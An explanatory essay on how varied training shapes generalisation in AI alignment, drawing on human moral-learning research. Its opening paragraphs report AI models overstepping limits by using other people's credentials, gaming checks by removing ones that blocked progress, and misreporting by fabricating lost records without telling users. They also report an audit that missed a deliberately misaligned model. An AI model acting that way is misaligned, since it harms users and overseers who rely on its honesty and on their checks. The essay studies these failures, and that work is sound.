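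Replays can only cover situations that someone has already encountered, so a developer replaying conversations from 2026 would not have found the refusals in 2027. Replays are also a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 replays will miss it.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for rare failures. It gives them a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, watch how a model responds and try again. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests for later models.

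Real use still turns up failures that these methods miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model that could work on open-ended problems for long periods. The model failed in new ways that pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

The quality of a test may also depend on the model being tested. Redwood Research, commenting on Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, argues that success in aligning a model and success in assessing it may be more closely linked than one would hope. If the model were misaligned, the assessment would also be less reliable than the other evidence suggested. Redwood adds that, in a trial, Anthropic's auditing methods failed to catch a similarly capable model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

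## What does human moral learning suggest about variety of experience?

Children, like models, learn how to behave from a limited range of situations and then have to act in new ones. People who hope that varied training will give a model good values sometimes point to human upbringing as a precedent. Research on people gives that hope some support, but it also shows that variety sometimes fails to help and that many people who are honest in one setting are dishonest in another.

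### Slower practice, broader skill

A tennis player who always serves from the same spot to the same corner improves quickly, but may struggle from anywhere else. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, found this pattern in many fields. Variety tends to make learning harder at first but helps learners generalise later.

*The role of variability* (2022), a review from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, separates at least four kinds of variety: the number of examples, how much they differ, how many situations they appear in, and how practice is scheduled. The review draws on more than 150 studies but notes that nobody had compared the four directly. It gives three possible reasons why variety helps: varied examples show which features matter, they represent the real world better, and they force learners to reconstruct what they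 remember instead of repeating it. The first two reasons apply equally well to models, but the third has no obvious counterpart in ordinary training.

Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor (2024), in *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, had people steer a ship across a grid to an anchor using three keys, which moved it right, diagonally up to the left, or diagonally down to the left. One group of 16 people always practised with the same start and target, and another 16 practised with four start-target pairs. Each person had 260 practice trials. The single-pair group did better for roughly the first 60, but the groups were level by the end. When new pairs appeared, the single-pair group did much worse than it had at the end of practice, while the four-pair group showed no significant decline.

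The single-pair group also did worse in a second experiment, with new targets just one move away, so its trouble wasn't only with planning long routes. The researchers think it relied more on habits, such as pressing a certain key at a certain point, while the four-pair group relied more on knowing what each key did. During practice, the four-pair group was more willing to make moves that seemed to take the ship away from the anchor but shortened the route.

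A little variety early on seemed to be enough for people to cope with new targets later. In a third experiment, 16 people did 80 trials with four pairs and then 1,000 trials with a single pair. By the end they were responding quickly, apparently out of habit. When new targets appeared, they slowed down and did about as well as they had straight after the varied practice.

### When variety doesn't help

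The wider evidence is less consistent. Gorman's doctoral dissertation on varied practice describes a 1978 experiment in which blindfolded children threw beanbags at a target. Some practised only from three feet away, and others from two and four feet. Twelve weeks later, the second group did better from three feet, a distance it had never practised. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with adults, varied practice helped at new distances but gave no advantage at the distance the other group had practised.

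Experiments on sorting dot patterns have produced opposite results about whether varied training helps. In 1968, people who trained on more distorted patterns were better at classifying new distorted ones, but they also tended to get more practice. In a 2024 experiment, everyone got the same amount of practice, and the people who trained on less varied patterns did better. The two experiments also used different kinds of pattern, so practice may not fully explain the difference.

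The benefit of variety can also depend on prior knowledge. Gorman discusses a study of probability problems in which varied examples helped people who already knew something about the subject, while beginners did better with similar ones. A short introductory lesson made people benefit more from variety. The researchers' explanation was that learners have to notice what the examples have in common before variety can help them.

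Varying irrelevant features also has mixed effects. In *All the Right Noises* (2017), two-year-olds retained new words only when the colour of the background varied. But *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude* (2019) found good evidence that hearing several speakers, instead of one, did not help people generalise what they had learned about Mandarin tones. In *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* (2025), varying the position of a pattern's light and dark bands helped, but varying the contrast between them did not. The irrelevance of a feature to a task is therefore not enough to predict whether varying it will help.

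Varied examples can also teach a learner which features to use. Perry, Samuelson and colleagues (2010), in *Learn locally, think globally*, taught 16 toddlers the names of 12 object categories. Half of the children saw very similar examples of each category and half saw varied ones. All of them learned the names, but the children who saw varied examples also applied them to new objects. When these children learned other new names, they came to extend them to things of the same shape for solid objects and of the same material for non-solid ones. Their vocabularies also grew faster outside the laboratory. Each group had only eight children, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

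### How far does a rule reach?

A child who is told off for taking a toy learns that this act was wrong, but not how far the rule extends. It might cover all taking, or only taking from friends. Similarly, a game agent trained with the coin always beside the wall could learn to seek either the coin or the wall.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people deal with this partly through the *size principle*, which favours the narrowest rule that covers all the examples. If someone draws $n$ examples at random from the cases that a rule $h$ covers, the probability of getting those particular examples is

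$$p(D\mid h)=\left[\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right]^{n}$$

Suppose someone rolls a die eight times and never gets more than 4. A four-sided die and a ten-sided die could both produce these rolls, but each roll is 2.5 times as likely with the four-sided die, so all eight together favour the four-sided die by about 1,500 to 1.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, tested whether people reason like this about rules. They showed 480 adults an island with two imaginary groups, where the same share of each group wore, for example, ribbons. They then showed the participants four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and described them as breaking a rule. The table shows how many participants thought a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking it, and how strongly the size principle favours a rule for one group only.

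| Sampled group's share of the island | Applied the rule to the other group | Evidence for a narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 625 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 16 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 100% (other group lives elsewhere) | 71% | 1 to 1 |

People's judgements moved in the predicted direction, but much less sharply than the formula implies. If the percentages represent degrees of belief, a learner would have to start out about 240 times as confident in the broad rule as in the narrow one to match the first row, but only about twice as confident to match the third. Participants may have differed in their starting expectations, which could explain some of this. They generally leaned toward broad rules. Also, a ban on ribbons is not a typical moral rule.

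Earlier rules also affect how people interpret a new one. People tend to assume that a rule forbids causing an outcome but doesn't forbid merely allowing it. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports experiments in which participants who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to read the next rule the same way. Three such rules had more effect than one. A person's inductive bias about rules may therefore come partly from the range of rules they have already encountered, much as a language model's comes partly from pretraining.

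The size principle assumes that someone drew the examples from all the cases the rule covers, which may not hold for models. Under that assumption, it would be a strange coincidence for a broad rule to yield examples from only one small group. Old-fashioned bird names made GPT-4.1 talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century. A person who saw those names might well ask why they were all for birds, but for the model, the absence of other subjects was evidence only if it considered how the questions were chosen.

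### Hitting, pyjamas and other people's interests

The developmental psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana found that even preschool children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They tend to say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that a rule about where to sit depends on the teacher. Turiel's explanation is that children get different evidence about the two kinds of rule. Hitting makes someone cry whether or not an adult objects, but nobody gets hurt when a child sits in the wrong place. A teacher's permission to hit is a distinguishing situation, because "don't hurt people" and "do what the teacher says" lead to different judgments.

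People also treat consensus as evidence that a moral claim holds universally, as Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics*. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, describes a comparison with an Australian child who may believe that July is a winter month everywhere until people in films call it a summer month. Similarly, disagreement about marrying cousins could lead someone to treat the rule against it as relative to a society, while "stealing is wrong" continues to seem universal.

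Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a computational model of how a child learns whose interests count. In simplified form, it represents the value that person $i$ places on an outcome as

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_{ij}R_j$$

where $R_i$ is what person $i$ gets from the outcome and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to the welfare of person $j$. If a father gives up one hour to save a neighbour two, a child can infer that he gives the neighbour a weight of at least 0.5. The model assumes that such weights follow from a few principles, such as favouring relatives or treating everyone equally, so a single choice can be informative about people the child has never seen him help. But if the child only ever sees him help relatives, both principles fit. The child then forms its own values partly by matching those of people it cares about, and partly by adjusting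 its principles to fit its own attachments.

### Do explanations help?

Parents can narrow down the rules a child might infer by giving a reason. A child who hears "Don't bite, it hurts her" can work out that kicking is wrong too. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called this kind of explanation *induction* and contrasted it with *power assertion*, which relies on threats and punishment. In a 1967 study of children aged about 12 and 13, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that, in middle-class families, children whose mothers used more induction tended to show more signs of having made moral standards their own, such as guilt about doing wrong, while those whose mothers used more power assertion tended to show fewer. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families.

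This evidence is correlational. Parents may find it easier to reason with a child who is already considerate, and parents who explain things may also differ in warmth or pass on different genes. The evidence that reasons help is better controlled for language models, because researchers can train copies of the same model on different responses to similar situations. The explanations people receive are also rarely complete. As May points out, parents seldom spell out the exceptions to a rule against lying, and children probably learn about white lies partly by seeing that nobody gets punished for them.

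### Honest in one setting and not in another

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal in classrooms, at home, in games and in athletic contests. The children did not know that anyone could detect what they did. The average correlation between honesty on different kinds of test was only about 0.23. But children who copied from an answer key once were very likely to do so on a similar test months later, with a correlation of about 0.8. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations.

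Later researchers thought that this conclusion went too far. In 1963, Roger Burton reanalysed the more reliable tests and found that a single general factor accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the variation. A single test is also a noisy measure, since a child might not want a particular prize or might not notice the answer key. If tests have an average correlation of $r$ with one another, the average of $k$ tests should correlate with the average of $k$ similar tests by

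$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.23$ and nine tests, this gives 0.73. A child's average honesty over nine settings is therefore a good predictor of their average over nine others, even though honesty in one setting only weakly predicts honesty in another.

A teacher choosing a reliable pupil might care more about the average, while a developer worried about one disastrous action by an AI system has more reason to focus on the low correlation between individual settings. OpenAI's tests of its models, which measured more than honesty, were also only weakly correlated with one another, so a good result on one test was weak evidence about another.

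The Hartshorne and May studies make it hard to argue that ordinary childhood is varied enough to make honesty general. The children in them had spent time with family, friends and teachers, and most had presumably heard many times that cheating was wrong. Some had probably also learned that adults punished cheating in class but mostly ignored it in games.

### A principle or a habit?

Children's moral learning offers a rough analogy for training models. A child who meets a rule in one kind of situation can follow it by habit. If the child meets it in many situations and hears the reasons for it, those habits no longer fit every case, but a principle does. May suggests that the learning mechanisms Nichols describes could help engineers give AI systems moral competence.

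The ship experiment fits this account, but steering a ship involves no moral choice. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) studied moral choices in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. In four experiments with 2,328 people in total, each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, they read what happened. For some participants, the choice based on costs and benefits always turned out well and the rule-based choice badly, while for the others it was the reverse.

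In the first experiment, the share making the cost-benefit choice rose from 52% to 68% when that choice led to good outcomes, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule did. People varied more in what they learned, which could be about a general strategy, such as trusting moral rules, or only about whether to act or hold back. The researchers mixed dilemmas where acting followed the rule with dilemmas where acting broke it, so acting was not a reliable proxy for either strategy.

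Maier and colleagues fitted two kinds of model to each participant's choices, one in which people learn about strategies and one in which they learn about acting or holding back. In the second experiment, the strategy models fitted best for 89% of participants when cost-benefit reasoning worked, but for only 28% when following rules worked. The other kind fitted better for 67% of that second group. The researchers could not explain the difference between the conditions.

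Whether learning carried over to a new setting depended on what people had learned. In the fourth experiment, participants took part about two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. Those whose earlier choices strongly suggested that they had learned about strategies differed in their moral attitudes and charitable donations, in line with the outcomes they had seen. In the third experiment, the effect on donations was not statistically significant when averaged over all participants.

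Varied cases with consistent feedback therefore taught some people a general strategy and others something narrower. The feedback influenced which strategy they learned more than the variety did, since the same dilemmas could make people trust moral rules more or less depending on the feedback. Similarly, varied training did little for OpenAI's models when it rewarded general helpfulness instead of the intended traits.

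### Where children and models differ

Children start with social motives that no parent had to teach. They become attached to people, want approval and often get upset when someone else cries. According to May, even Nichols, who emphasises statistical learning, thinks emotions are essential to normal human moral thinking. These motives act as an inductive bias toward caring about other people, so experience mainly has to direct that concern. A language model gets its bias from human writing, which teaches it about these motives in detail but may or may not give it the same motives.

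People also choose many of their own experiences. A child who wonders whether a rule applies to a younger brother can test it or ask. This resembles a training method that searches for situations that distinguish between possible rules, except that the learner decides what to look for. In supervised fine-tuning, the model doesn't choose its examples. But choosing doesn't always help people learn, because someone who cheats can avoid people who would object.

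The participants on the imaginary island needed only four examples, while alignment training often uses thousands. Four were enough because the participants already knew a great deal about groups and rules. Language models also begin fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge, from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so we learn little by comparing the number of examples alone. It would be better to compare how much each learner's prior knowledge favours the intended rule.

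Lasting relationships give people repeated feedback that most models do not get. A friend may remember a lie for years and may bring it up in a very different setting. Most users can't correct a model this way, because their conversations do not change its weights. But relationships also give people a reason to behave well only when their friends will find out, so part of human reliability may depend on being observed.

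Finally, people with varied experience still disagree. Maier and colleagues mention a courtroom play about a pilot who shoots down a hijacked airliner with 164 people aboard to save 70,000 in a stadium. About 36% of the audience judged him guilty. Some disagreement may come from people applying a shared principle differently, but participants in the dilemma experiments began almost evenly split between following rules and cost-benefit reasoning. Varied experience doesn't seem to lead everyone to the same principle, let alone to one somebody chose in advance.

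People sometimes change their principles without meeting a new type of case. May argues that many Americans became more accepting of gay people after a child, friend or colleague came out. They already respected that person and had to reconcile this with their general view. The experience changed their minds only because they cared about being consistent, and they could also have become consistent by rejecting the person. A model trained on data containing the same kind of conflict might instead learn a separate response for each case.

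### Predictions for models

Several parts of the analogy are specific enough to test. The ship experiment suggests that a short period of varied training can protect generalisation through a long period of uniform training. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same varied alignment examples. One copy would train on them before a long run of narrow reinforcement learning, and the other would train on them at intervals throughout the run. The outcome is uncertain because the benefits of Anthropic's constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning, while those of OpenAI's stories mostly did not.

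The probability lesson suggests that varied cases should help more when a model already understands what they have in common. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on an explanation of a principle and then on varied cases, and another copy on the same cases and then the explanation. If the analogy holds, the first copy should generalise better, and its advantage should be smaller when the cases are all alike.

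Researchers could test whether a model follows the size principle by fine-tuning copies of it on the same old-fashioned bird names, after first training the copies on different accounts of where the examples came from. One account would describe them as a random sample of everything the assistant says, and the other as a selection from a website about birds. If the model reasons about sampling, it should be more likely to limit the old-fashioned style to birds under the first account, because a random sample should have included other subjects. If the accounts make no difference, the model probably isn't using the absence of other subjects as evidence.

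The dilemma experiments suggest a way to predict which models will generalise. Researchers could train many small models on the same varied dilemmas, use each model's choices to infer whether it had learned a strategy or a narrower rule, and then test it on a different kind of task. The effects of inherited motives and lifelong friendships are much harder to test, because nobody knows how to add these to a model without changing anything else. The results could also bear on theories of human learning. May notes that AI systems' failure to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do might be evidence against Nichols's account of how children learn them.
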